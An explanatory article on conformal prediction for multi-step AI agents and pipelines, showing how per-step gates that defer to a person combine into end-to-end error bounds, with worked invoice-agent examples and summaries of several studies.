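# Combining per-step acceptance guarantees into end-to-end error bounds for multi-step AI agents and pipelines

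## What a guarantee on a single step promises

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. It might search a database, read the result, pick a tool and fill in a form, and each choice depends partly on what the earlier actions returned. A pipeline is a fixed chain of models, each of which takes the previous model's output as its input. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) gives the example of a pipeline that finds names in a text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and then assigns it a type, such as person or organisation. One decision in an agent or pipeline is a step, and one complete attempt at the task is a run, which papers often call a "trajectory".

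A designer can put a gate at each step. The gate is a rule that accepts the model's output when confidence is high enough and otherwise withholds it, so that the run stops or a person decides. Statisticians have good methods for bounding the error rate of one gate. Users mostly care whether the whole run comes out right, and bounds on single gates are not enough to determine that.

For example, an office agent might process supplier invoices in ten steps. These include finding the invoice in a mailbox, reading the supplier's name, matching the purchase order, picking a budget account, choosing an approver, scheduling the payment and filing the document. A run fails if it contains at least one wrong step that nobody corrects, such as booking the invoice to the wrong account. This failure is the end-to-end error, and the process owner will tolerate it in up to 10% of runs.

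Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the same idea as a product. Let Yₜ equal 1 if step t is right and 0 if it is wrong. A run of T steps then succeeds when Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_T = 1. They note that this only works if no later step can repair an earlier failure. An agent that retries a failed search can take a wrong step and still deliver a good result, so the definition above counts only uncorrected errors.

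### The split conformal recipe

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, is a widely used way to bound a gate's error. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. The recipe below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) and adds a decision rule at the end.

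1. Pick a score that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. For a model that assigns probabilities, a standard choice is 1 minus the probability of that candidate.
2. Collect n calibration cases, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of the *right* answer in each.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold (the brackets mean "round up").
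4. For a new case, score every candidate and keep each one whose score does not exceed the threshold. The surviving candidates form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one candidate survives, act on it. Otherwise stop or ask a person.

The first four items describe conformal prediction itself. The fifth turns it into a gate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *Robots That Ask For Help* for robots that plan with a language model.

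Suppose the invoice agent has four budget accounts to choose from, and its owner has labelled 19 old invoices. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Say the three highest scores are 0.64, 0.71 and 0.93. The threshold is then 0.71, so a candidate survives if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.29. Three new invoices might go like this:

| Invoice | Travel | Training | Software | Supplies | Prediction set | Gate |
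|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bill | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Travel | Acts |
| Conference fee | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Travel, Training | Asks |
| Unclear receipt | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | Empty | Asks |

An agent without a gate would have booked the conference fee to Training, its top answer. The empty set in the last row is valid because no account scored as well as correct answers usually do.

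The calibration set can also be too small for the recipe to rule out any candidates. With α = 0.1 and only eight calibration cases, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so every candidate survives and the gate never acts alone.

### Why it works, and what it assumes

The argument uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new invoice is the same sort of case as the 19 calibration invoices, the unknown score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. The right answer is kept exactly when its score falls in the lowest 18 places (ignoring ties), which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability of keeping the right answer is at least 1−α and, without ties, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1).

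This argument holds even if the model is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score of pure random noise gives valid sets, because each set holds a random selection of candidates large enough to include the right one as often as the guarantee requires. A bad model produces long candidate lists, and under the rule above, the system asks a person when the list is long.

"The same sort of case" means, precisely, that the cases are exchangeable. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define a sequence of random cases as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement, although each card depends on the ones before it. If the calibration set is last spring's invoices and the company has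 since changed suppliers, a new invoice is not exchangeable with that set. Its score may land at the top of the list far more often than one time in twenty, and the 90% guarantee no longer follows.

### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

The recipe guarantees that the prediction set contains the right answer with probability at least 1−α. Statisticians call this probability coverage, and its complement miscoverage. The guarantee is **marginal**, meaning that the probability is averaged over both the draw of the new case and the draw of the calibration set. Coverage can therefore be much lower for some groups than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. Sets that always cover the first group and never the second have exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, the invoice agent's gate could miss on every foreign invoice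 and still meet its target.

A **calibration-conditional** guarantee applies to the particular calibration set the owner has. The owner will label one set and fix one threshold, so an average over other possible calibration sets is of limited use. Once the gate is in place, its coverage over an endless stream of new cases is a fixed number that depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters n+1−v and v, where v = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ (rounded down).

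With the 19 invoices, the gate's true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution across calibration draws. The mean is 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires, but the spread is wide. About 42% of calibration draws produce a gate with true coverage below 90%, and about 8% produce one below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration cases, which at α = 0.1 typically puts the coverage between 88% and 92%.

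A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with the unlucky draws by naming a small probability δ for them:

> With probability at least 1−δ over calibration draws, the coverage of the deployed gate is at least Beta⁻¹(δ; n+1−v, v).

Here Beta⁻¹(δ; …) is the δ-quantile of coverage, the value that coverage falls below in a share δ of calibration draws. To raise this floor to the coverage the owner wants, the designer runs the same procedure with a smaller nominal miss rate α. With the 400 calibration cases and δ = 0.01 that Ren and colleagues used, a 90% floor requires an α of just under 7% instead of 10%, so the gate keeps more candidates and the agent asks for help more often.

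Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this stronger guarantee for independent draws from one distribution. They explain that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the quantiles of the calibration scores then may not settle near the true ones. The guarantee still doesn't ensure coverage on the foreign invoices in particular, because the deployed gate's coverage is an average over all kinds of new cases.

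**Selective risk.** Both guarantees so far count every case, including those that the gate passes to a person. Often the owner wants to know the selective risk, which is how often the agent is wrong when it acts alone. Coverage does not control this rate, which *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) writes as the conditional probability P(answer is wrong | system did not abstain).

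*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows how much coverage and selective risk can differ, using a two-class problem with a 90% coverage target. In one scenario, 80% of the sets contain only the correct class, 10% contain both classes and 10% contain only the wrong class. In another, 90% contain both classes and 10% contain only the wrong class. Coverage is 90% in both scenarios. The selective risk of a gate that acts on single-candidate sets is about 11% in the first (10 wrong out of 90) and 100% in the second.

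Real data can resemble the bad scenario, though less extremely. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) predicts preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Its coverage came close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of its prediction sets contained both outcomes. A set with both outcomes always includes the correct one, so essentially all the misses, about 10% of cases, must be among the 27.3% of sets that gave a single answer. The error rate among those sets is therefore more than a third, which is a good reason to report their accuracy separately, as the study recommends.

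Single-answer sets are often more accurate than the rest, and Mehrtens and colleagues found this in their skin-lesion data. They attribute the pattern to the model's confidence ranking. The conformal threshold neither causes nor guarantees it.

A guarantee on selective risk therefore needs a different calibration method. The conformal quantile does not work here because a stricter confidence cutoff does not always lower the error rate among the accepted cases. In Angelopoulos and Bates's version, the designer starts with a very strict cutoff and relaxes it gradually. At each cutoff, the designer uses the number of accepted calibration cases and the errors among them to compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate, and stops before that limit exceeds α. The resulting guarantee is selective because it counts only accepted cases, and calibration-conditional because it holds with probability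 1−δ over calibration draws.

### Coverage and the accuracy of the top answer

Coverage is also different from accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's highest-probability candidate is right. Accuracy depends on the model, while the owner choses the coverage level and the set grows or shrinks to meet it. A model whose top answer is right 60% of the time can have 90% coverage by keeping several candidates.

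Miscoverage can also be much higher than the rate of wrong actions. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated classifiers of network attacks on one dataset and then ran them on traffic from another. Miscoverage was 100% in all twelve tests, even though the top answer was right as often as 78% of the time. The cause was empty prediction sets, which made up 96% to 100% of the total. The right label could rank first and still fail a threshold calibrated on different traffic. A gate that acts only on single-candidate sets would have taken almost no wrong actions there, because it would rarely have acted. Li therefore warns against confusing the miscoverage rate with the rate at which a system escalates to people. The system's owner can observe escalations as they happen but can identify misses only once somebody supplies the right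 answers.

### From one step to a whole run

Coverage connects to end-to-end error if we assume that whenever the gate asks a person for help, the person picks the right answer if it is in the set and never picks a wrong one. A step can then go wrong only if its prediction set lacks the right answer. Li uses the term trajectory coverage for the event that every set in a run contains the right answer, and such a run has no uncorrected error. The invoice owner needs trajectory coverage in at least 90% of runs, and the natural first attempt is to calibrate each gate at 90%.

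Kotte works through a three-step example. If each set contains the right answer exactly 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, the probability that all three sets contain it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. So 27.1% of runs contain at least one miss, although every gate meets its target. For the ten-step invoice task, the probability of no misses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of runs would contain a miss, compared with the 10% failure rate the owner had agreed to.

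Real steps are rarely independent, so the true figure can be better or worse than the product. On a three-stage pipeline for news text with each stage calibrated separately at 90%, Kotte measured joint coverage of 86.5%, which is well above the 72.9% expected from independent stages but still short of the target. That experiment scored the probability of the predicted label rather than the correct one, so the result is better evidence of how confidence correlates across stages than of how often the labels were right. Lin and colleagues give a simpler example with two steps that depend on the same fair coin flip, each succeeding half the time. The run also succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but it never succeeds if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

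## Adding up error budgets with the union bound

The owner of the invoice agent wants at most 10% of runs to contain an uncorrected error, but ten gates that each miss 10% of the time do not achieve that. A simple fix is to tighten the gates until their miss rates add up to 10%. Each step's share of that total is its error budget. This works however the steps depend on each other, because of a basic rule of probability called the union bound, or Boole's inequality.

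### Why the sum is a safe limit

Let Eₜ be the event that step t contains an uncorrected error, and let N be the number of such steps in a run. If a run ends early, the steps it never reached count as error-free. The proof has three parts:

1. A run fails when N is at least 1. Score each failed run 1 and every other run 0. The score is never larger than N.
2. The average score, which is the probability of failure, is therefore at most the average of N.
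3. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on each other. So the average of N is P(E₁) + … + P(E_T).

If every step keeps to its budget, meaning P(Eₜ) ≤ αₜ, it follows that

> P(run fails) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 runs and each of its ten steps goes wrong in ten of them, for a total of 100 errors. If every error falls in a different run, 100 runs fail, which matches the union bound of 10%, but only 1% of runs fail if the same ten runs contain all the errors. The per-step rates are the same in both cases, so they can't give a tighter bound on their own, although data on how often errors coincide can give one. Statisticians call an equal split of the error budget, with α/T for each of T steps, the Bonferroni correction.

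### Splitting failure by the first wrong step

Every failed run has exactly one first wrong step. The probability of failure therefore equals the sum, over all steps t, of the probability that the first error happens at step t. Each of these terms is at most P(Eₜ), which proves the union bound a second time. The bound can be loose because it also counts later errors in runs that have already failed.

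The hazard hₜ is the probability of an error at step t, given none so far. To finish without an error, a run has to get past each step in turn, so P(no error) = (1−h₁)(1−h₂)…(1−h_T). If every hazard is within its budget, hₜ ≤ αₜ, then

> P(run fails) ≤ 1 − (1−α₁)(1−α₂)…(1−α_T).

This product form requires each budget to hold among the runs that are still free of errors when they reach the step. The steps don't have to be independent, even though the formula looks like the one for independent steps. Li proves both bounds and notes that ordinary split conformal prediction does not automatically meet the stronger condition on each budget.

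For example, when every error in the 1,000 runs falls in a different run, 90 runs have already failed before step ten. Step ten then goes wrong in 10 of the remaining 910, a hazard of 1.1%. Its error rate over all 1,000 runs is still 1%, so a conformal guarantee of 1% holds even though the hazard exceeds 1%. In total, 10% of runs fail, more than the 9.56% that the product form would allow.

A designer could obtain the stronger condition by calibrating the gates in order. After fixing the first gate, the designer collects fresh labelled runs, keeps only those in which the first gate's set contained the right answer, and calibrates the second gate on them. Each later gate requires another fresh batch of runs.

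This work tightens the limit only slightly. Ten steps at 1% each give a limit of 10% under the union bound and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.56% under the product form. With a total budget of 10%, the product form lets each gate miss 1.05% of the time instead of 1%. The two limits never differ by more than half the square of the total budget, or half a percentage point for a total of 10%. The difference becomes large only when the budgets are too large to be useful. With ten steps at 10% each, the union bound gives 100% and the product form 65%.

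### What smaller budgets do to each gate

When the error budget is split equally across steps, each gate gets a smaller share as the task gets longer. With 999 calibration cases and a 10% budget for a single step, the conformal threshold is the 900th smallest score, with 99 scores above it. With ten steps, each gate gets 1%, and the threshold is the 990th smallest score, with only nine above it. Each gate then rules out a candidate only if it scores worse than almost every right answer in the calibration set.

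How much more often the gate abstains depends on the model. For example, suppose a step has two possible answers and the model's stated probabilities are accurate. Let m be the probability it gives to the less likely answer, and suppose m is below x in a share (2x)^¼ of cases. Then m is under about 3% in half of all cases, and the top answer is right 90% of the time. The gate keeps every answer whose probability is at least a cutoff c, so it asks a person when m is at least c and acts otherwise. It drops the correct answer in a share 0.1 × (2c)^1.25 of cases. Setting that share equal to the step's budget gives the last three columns below.

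| Steps in the task | Budget per step | Scores above the threshold (of 999) | Cutoff c | Cases where the gate asks | Average questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 49 | 0.29 | 13% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2% | 19 | 0.14 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 0.08 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 4 | 0.05 | 45% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.01 | 60% | 60 |

The number of questions grows faster than the number of steps, because adding steps adds gates and makes each gate trigger questions more often. With 101 steps, the threshold would have to be the 1,000th smallest of 999 scores, which doesn't exist, so every step would trigger a question.

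A smaller budget can sometimes reduce the number of questions sent to a person. In Li's two-step pipeline for classifying network attacks, with a 5% budget per step, fewer than 0.1% of prediction sets held two or more labels and about 4% were empty. The classifiers were accurate enough that the threshold mostly removed correct labels with slightly lower confidence than usual. A gate that acts only on single-label sets would send every empty set to a person. Tightening the budget adds candidates, so it would first fill some of the empty sets, which means fewer questions. The drawback shown in the table begins once sets start to hold several labels.

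### Splitting the confidence level as well

Adding marginal guarantees gives only another marginal guarantee, so the particular chain of gates that the owner deploys can still exceed the total error budget. Li set a target of 90% and measured an average trajectory coverage of 92.7% over twelve combinations of dataset and language model, but one combination reached only 89.4%. Li attributes the shortfall to ordinary calibration noise, which a marginal guarantee allows.

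A bound on the deployed chain needs a calibration-conditional guarantee for every gate, each with its own failure probability δₜ. Applying the union bound to the unlucky draws gives:

> With probability at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δ_T) over the random draw of calibration data, the deployed chain fails in at most a fraction α₁ + … + α_T of runs.

The designer therefore has two totals to divide. If each gate has a 1% error budget and 1,000 independent calibration cases, the marginal recipe leaves nine calibration scores above the threshold. For 95% confidence in one gate alone, the threshold has to rise until only four scores lie above it. For 95% confidence in ten gates at once, each gate gets δ = 0.5%, and only two scores may lie above the threshold. The gates may share the same calibration runs, because the union bound holds even when one unlucky sample affects several gates.

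### TRAQ: a retriever and a language model

Retrieval-augmented question answering is a two-step pipeline in which a retriever finds passages in a source such as Wikipedia and a language model answers from them. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, divided the total budget between the two steps, so that α_Ret + α_LLM = α. Their method works as follows:

1. The retriever keeps every passage whose similarity to the question clears a threshold. Calibration on questions with a known most relevant passage ensures that this passage is missing with probability at most α_Ret.
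2. For each kept passage, the language model writes 30 answers. Software groups answers with the same meaning, and the share of answers in a group serves as its confidence. Groups that clear a second threshold form the answer set.
3. The final set combines the answer sets from all kept passages.

The designer calibrates the second threshold on the *known relevant* passage, whatever the retriever would have returned, so adjusting the retriever doesn't change the threshold's miss rate of at most α_LLM. The language model reads every passage the retriever keeps, so the final set can lack a correct answer only if the retriever dropped the relevant passage or the answer set for that passage lacked a correct answer. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most α_Ret + α_LLM. For a calibration-conditional guarantee, each step also gets half of δ.

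Any split of α gives the same guarantee, so Li and colleagues searched for the split that gave the smallest final answer sets. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the results depend on the settings and uses it to choose the next setting to try. In each round, they picked a split, computed both thresholds on a separate optimisation set, counted the distinct meanings in the final answer sets and updated the model. They then calibrated again with the best split, using data the search had not used.

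They tested the method with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on general-knowledge and biomedical questions, using 300 questions per dataset for calibration, 300 for the search and 400 for testing. Average coverage met the targets, and usually exceeded them because the language model sometimes answered correctly from an irrelevant passage. At coverage targets of 80% and 90%, the search reduced the average set size by 16.2% compared with the same method without it. The gain was uneven. These are the average numbers of distinct meanings per set with GPT-3.5 at the 90% target:

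| Dataset | Marginal, no search | Marginal, with search | Calibration-conditional, no search | Calibration-conditional, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 10.3 | 8.9 | 21.3 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| SQuAD | 14.1 | 12.6 | 25.9 | 21.3 |

In most of these cases, moving to a calibration-conditional guarantee had a larger effect than the search. On BioASQ, it nearly doubled the set size, from 8.9 to 16.3, even with the search. With sets this large, a gate that acts only when the set contains a single answer would probably rarely act.

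The guarantee applies only when the relevant passage is among the retriever's top 20 and a correct answer is among the 30 samples. Li and colleagues kept only questions that met both conditions. On BioASQ, their retriever placed the relevant passage in its top 20 for 75.7% of test questions. Anyone who wants a bound for all questions would have to count the other 24.3% as failures too, or retrieve more passages. For questions that the language model cannot answer even from the relevant passage, Li and colleagues propose a calibrated rule that adds "I do not know" to the set.

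### Programs that call learned models

Many pipelines mix learned models with ordinary code. For example, a program might run an object detector on a photo, then count the people within 300 pixels of the left edge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) shows how to carry prediction sets through such "neurosymbolic" programs, which combine neural networks with code.

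The method replaces the detector's single output with a set of possible outputs. The rest of the program runs on sets using abstract interpretation, a technique that tracks a range sure to contain every possible result. In one example photo, two people stand near the left edge, but the detector finds only one. Its prediction set has one definite and two possible people in that area, so the program returns a count between 1 and 3. Ordinary code needs no error budget, because it returns a range that contains the true result whenever its inputs contain the true values. But it can widen the range, and over a long program the final range may become too wide to be useful.

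To limit this, Ramalingam and colleagues also calibrate directly on the program's output. The program's plain answer is 1, and calibration gives a margin of 1, so the direct range is 0 to 2. The two ranges overlap from 1 to 2, which contains the true count and is narrower than either range. If the direct range misses with probability at most ε₀ and the other with probability at most ε₁, the overlap contains the truth with probability at least 1 − ε₀ − ε₁. To stay within the same total error budget, each range therefore has to be somewhat wider than it would be alone. The method can form such overlaps at every intermediate result, and the designer may split the budget equally or give more to the predictors that produce narrower sets.

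A loop causes a further problem because nobody knows in advance how many budgets it will need. In the worked example, a program reads images of digits one by one until it finds a digit above 5. The first call to the digit classifier gets ε/2 and the second gets ε/4. If later calls continue the pattern, the total never exceeds ε, however long the loop runs. But the budgets shrink quickly. With ε = 10%, the tenth call gets about 0.01%, and a gate with that budget needs more than 10,000 calibration cases before it can rule out anything. Later calls also have fewer cases available, since each call can use only the calibration examples that reach the same pass of the loop. Budgets that shrink more slowly, such as ε/(t(t+1)) for call t, also add up to at most ε and give the tenth call about 0.09%.

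Ramalingam and colleagues report that the method met its coverage guarantee with reasonably small sets on programs that process handwritten digits and everyday photos. *Quasar* (2025) applies the same approach to AI agents that act by writing code, where a variable that depends on another model's output holds a set of values. Its test error met a 10% target in an evaluation over 100 random splits of the data.

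### BucketedVaR: choosing agents and budgets together

Sometimes the designer can also choose which agents carry out the task. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) represents the options as a graph. Each edge is an agent that does one subtask, and each path from start to finish is a possible team. An agent's loss measures how badly it behaved, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle. A team's loss is the *largest* loss of any of its members.

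The goal is to find the team with the lowest value-at-risk, the smallest level ℓ that the team's loss exceeds with probability at most α. The union bound applies with "agent i's loss exceeds its own level ℓᵢ" as the error event. If each of these events has probability at most αᵢ, and the αᵢ add up to α, then the team's loss exceeds the largest of the ℓᵢ with probability at most α.

The best split makes all the ℓᵢ equal, at least when losses vary smoothly. If one agent's level were higher than the others', the designer could lower it by moving budget to that agent from the others. Agents that often incur high losses therefore receive larger budgets.

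Their algorithm, BucketedVaR, divides α into d equal portions and works through the graph from the start. For each point in the graph and each number of portions spent so far, it stores the best partial team and that team's level. To extend a team by one agent, it does the following:

1. It runs the new agent on sampled outputs of the stored team.
2. It tries each way of dividing the budget between the stored team and the new agent.
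3. It reads off the new agent's level from the sampled losses, and takes the larger of that level and the stored team's.
4. It keeps the option with the lowest result.

This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem using stored solutions to smaller ones. Its running time grows with the square of the number of points in the graph, even though the number of possible teams can grow exponentially.

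Shabadi and Alur prove that the result is close to the best possible if the agents' losses are independent. As the number of samples and portions grows, the level that BucketedVaR returns is at most the (1 − α + α²/2)-quantile of the best team's loss. With α = 10%, that is the 90.5% quantile instead of the 90%. This is the same small gap as before, because independent agents all stay within their levels with probability (1−α₁)(1−α₂)…, which is less than 1 − α + α²/2.

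The algorithm found the same team as an exhaustive search in each of four simulated control tasks, including a robot arm and a point moving through 16 rooms. At α = 10%, between 89.8% and 91.2% of 10,000 fresh runs stayed within the estimated level, close to the intended 90%. In the 16-room task, the eight agents received budgets of 1.6%, 0%, 1.0%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%.

These measurements are much better than what the theory guarantees for a finite sample. The finite-sample theorem replaces α with α + γ, where γ depends on the number of samples n, the number of points in the graph |V| and the permitted failure probability δ:

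> γ = |V| × √( ln(2(d+1)²|V|²/δ) / (2n) )

For the 16-room task, with 13 points, 100 portions, 10,000 samples and δ = 5%, γ is about 0.39. The theorem then guarantees only that the returned level is at least the 51% quantile of the team's loss. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples.

The union bound still holds when losses are correlated, but it becomes loose. In an artificial test, each agent's loss mixed a shared random number, with weight ρ, and a private one. The estimates stayed reasonable up to ρ = 0.5 and broke down at ρ = 1. The correlation between two agents' losses in this test is ρ², so ρ = 0.5 is a correlation of only 0.25. Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is plausible when losses measure an agent's behaviour instead of its success at the task. That seems doubtful for language-model agents that share a context, because one misleading document can affect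 several steps.

### When unequal budgets help

The union bound gives the same limit however a fixed total error budget is split across steps. The product form gives a slightly higher coverage floor when the budgets are equal, as Li proves. For example, two steps at 5% each give a floor of 90.25%, while 7% and 3% give 90.21%. The choice of split should therefore depend on how many questions it requires or how large it makes the sets.

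Equal budgets are a sensible default when the steps are similar. When the steps differ, the designer can reduce total abstentions by moving budget from steps where a small cut adds few abstentions to steps where a small increase prevents many. The split is best when moving a little more budget between any two steps no longer reduces the total.

Suppose nine of the invoice agent's ten steps are easy, with a model that is right 99% of the time, and one is hard, with a model that is right 90% of the time. Both models come from the same family as in the table above, with the exponent adjusted to fit the accuracy. With an error budget of 1% per step, the easy gates never trigger a question and the hard gate triggers one in 37% of runs. If each easy step instead gets 0.5% and the hard step 5.5%, the budgets still add up to 10%. Each easy gate then triggers a question about 1.4% of the time and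 the hard gate 11% of the time. The average falls from 0.37 questions per run to 0.24, with the same end-to-end guarantee.

Li compared three ways of splitting the error budget on the two-step security pipeline. With a total error budget of 5%, an equal split gave the highest trajectory coverage at 96.7%, compared with 96.1% for a 70/30 split and 95.9% for a 30/70 split. With a total of 10%, the equal split tied with the one that favoured the first step. Li didn't measure how often each split would send a case to a person, so the comparison doesn't show which one needs the least human review.

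A designer who searches for a good split and sets the thresholds on the same examples can lose the guarantee, because the search favours splits that happen to look good on those examples. TRAQ avoids this by choosing the split on a separate optimisation set. BucketedVaR reuses its samples and compensates with a larger γ, which has to cover every split the algorithm might have chosen.

The most unequal way to split the error budget is to give a step none of it and always send that step to a person. If the person always picks the right answer, the step contributes no errors, and the other gates can share the whole budget. This makes sense for a step where the gate would send most cases to a person anyway.

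## Why error rates among accepted steps do not simply add

The union bound adds probabilities over the same set of runs, but a selective risk covers only the cases that one gate accepted, and each gate accepts a different set. Suppose the invoice agent's owner has used the method in *Learn then Test* (2021) to certify that each of the ten gates is wrong in at most 1% of the steps it accepts. The ten figures add up to 10%, but as many as 26% of the runs that finish without help could be wrong. The owner could safely promise that at most 10% of all runs finish without help and are wrong.

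The derivations and worked numbers below are original to this text unless they come with a named source.

### Three promises about the same runs

Take 1,000 runs of the invoice agent. All ten gates accept in 350 of them, and 30 of these runs contain a wrong step. In the other 650, a person decides at least one withheld step, and 40 of those runs still contain an error that some other gate let through. The owner could report any of three rates:

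| Promise | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with help | Any run with an uncorrected error | 1,000 runs | 7% |
| Accepted and wrong | A run that passes every gate and contains an error | 1,000 runs | 3% |
| Error among accepted runs | A run that passes every gate and contains an error | 350 runs | 8.6% |

The guarantee that Ren and colleagues give for their robot covers the share of all new tasks it completes, with or without asking a person for help.

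Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, define single-decision versions of the other two promises. Marginal deployment risk is the average loss over all cases, counting withheld cases as zero. Selective deployment risk is the average loss over only the cases the system acts on. They consider the marginal version natural when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and the selective version suitable when every deployed case should be low-risk. A finance department that sets aside money for wrong payments might want the marginal version, while an auditor who receives a file of unattended runs needs the selective one.

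### Where adding works

Let Aₜ be the event that gate t accepts, and Wₜ the event that the agent's output at step t is wrong. The selective risk is αₜ = P(Wₜ | Aₜ). Over all runs, gate t therefore accepts a wrong output with probability αₜP(Aₜ). These products share one denominator, so the union bound applies:

> P(some gate accepts a wrong output) ≤ α₁P(A₁) + … + α_T P(A_T).

If people always decide the withheld steps correctly, the left-hand side is the error with help. Ten gates with 1% selective risk and 90% acceptance give a limit of 10 × 1% × 90% = 9%. The same limit covers the accepted-and-wrong rate, because in every accepted-and-wrong run some gate accepted an error.

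People also make mistakes, particularly on the hard cases that gates withhold. If a person gets a share βₜ of the withheld steps wrong, the limit grows by the sum of βₜ(1 − P(Aₜ)). With βₜ = 5% at every step, that adds five percentage points and raises the invoice agent's limit to 14%.

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that make 20 tool calls per run, assuming that human approval leaves 4% of errors in place and an automated check leaves 42%. Under their main policy, 69% of actions ran directly, with an average loss of about 0.5% when each failure is weighted by its harm. Yet 53% of runs contained at least one failed action, and 7% contained a failure with serious consequences. The harm weighting and the errors that survived checking explain part of this gap, but each run also has 20 tool calls that could fail.

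They also tested a ledger that adds up the estimated harm during a run and triggers more scrutiny once the total reaches a set limit. With the same amount of compute, the share of runs with a serious failure rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because the ledger directed scrutiny to low-risk actions late in the run. So a sum can validly bound risk and still be a poor rule for deciding when to ask for help.

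A model cascade sends a question to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one if the gate rejects the answer. At most one stage accepts each question, so the error rate over all questions is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions. A stage's contribution is not its selective risk, which is the error rate among only the questions it accepts. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its selective risk is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. In an agent's run, however, more than one gate can accept an error, and the run finishes unattended only if every gate accepts.

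The share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong can be low even when accepted runs are unreliable. For example, a gate that accepts 9% of runs, all of them wrong, meets a 10% target. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) bounds this share for tool-using agents by scoring each whole run and accepting it if the score is low enough. The bound allows any dependence between the steps of a run, but it doesn't limit how often accepted runs fail.

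Marginal risk, which averages over all tasks including refused ones, is easy to confuse with selective risk, the error rate among accepted tasks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, define an "admission risk" that is zero for a refused task and otherwise equals the probability that all of k generated programs fail. They describe their result as a limit on the risk of failure once the model admits a task, but their calibration controls an average that includes the zeros. With a 20% tolerance, a gate could admit a quarter of all tasks, fail on 80% of those, and still comply. Khosravi (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, notes that an earlier method for monitoring a model over time also controls marginal rather than selective risk.

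### Dividing by the runs that pass every gate

The error rate among accepted runs is the accepted-and-wrong rate divided by the probability that every gate accepts. Applying the limit above to the numerator gives:

> P(run is wrong | every gate accepts) ≤ (α₁P(A₁) + … + α_T P(A_T)) / P(A₁ and … and A_T).

If the ten gates accept independently, 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of runs pass them all. The bound is then 9% / 35%, or about 26%.

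These figures alone cannot give a better bound. In 10,000 runs, each gate accepts 9,000 times, and all ten accept in 3,487 runs. Suppose each gate accepts 90 wrong outputs, and all of these errors fall in those 3,487 runs, with no more than one per run. Each gate's error rate among accepted outputs is 90 out of 9,000, exactly 1%, but 900 of the 3,487 fully accepted runs are wrong, which is 25.8%.

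An agent could approach this pattern if an early mistake makes later steps look easy. For example, the invoice agent might open the record of a different supplier with a similar name. If that record is complete and tidy, every later gate may accept, whereas the right supplier's messy record would have triggered a question. Such mistakes are then more common among unattended runs than among all runs.

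If acceptance and error at each step are independent of what happens at the other steps, the error rate among accepted runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. The rate would be zero if every accepted error fell in a run where another step was referred for help. The per-step figures are therefore consistent with any rate from 0% to 26%.

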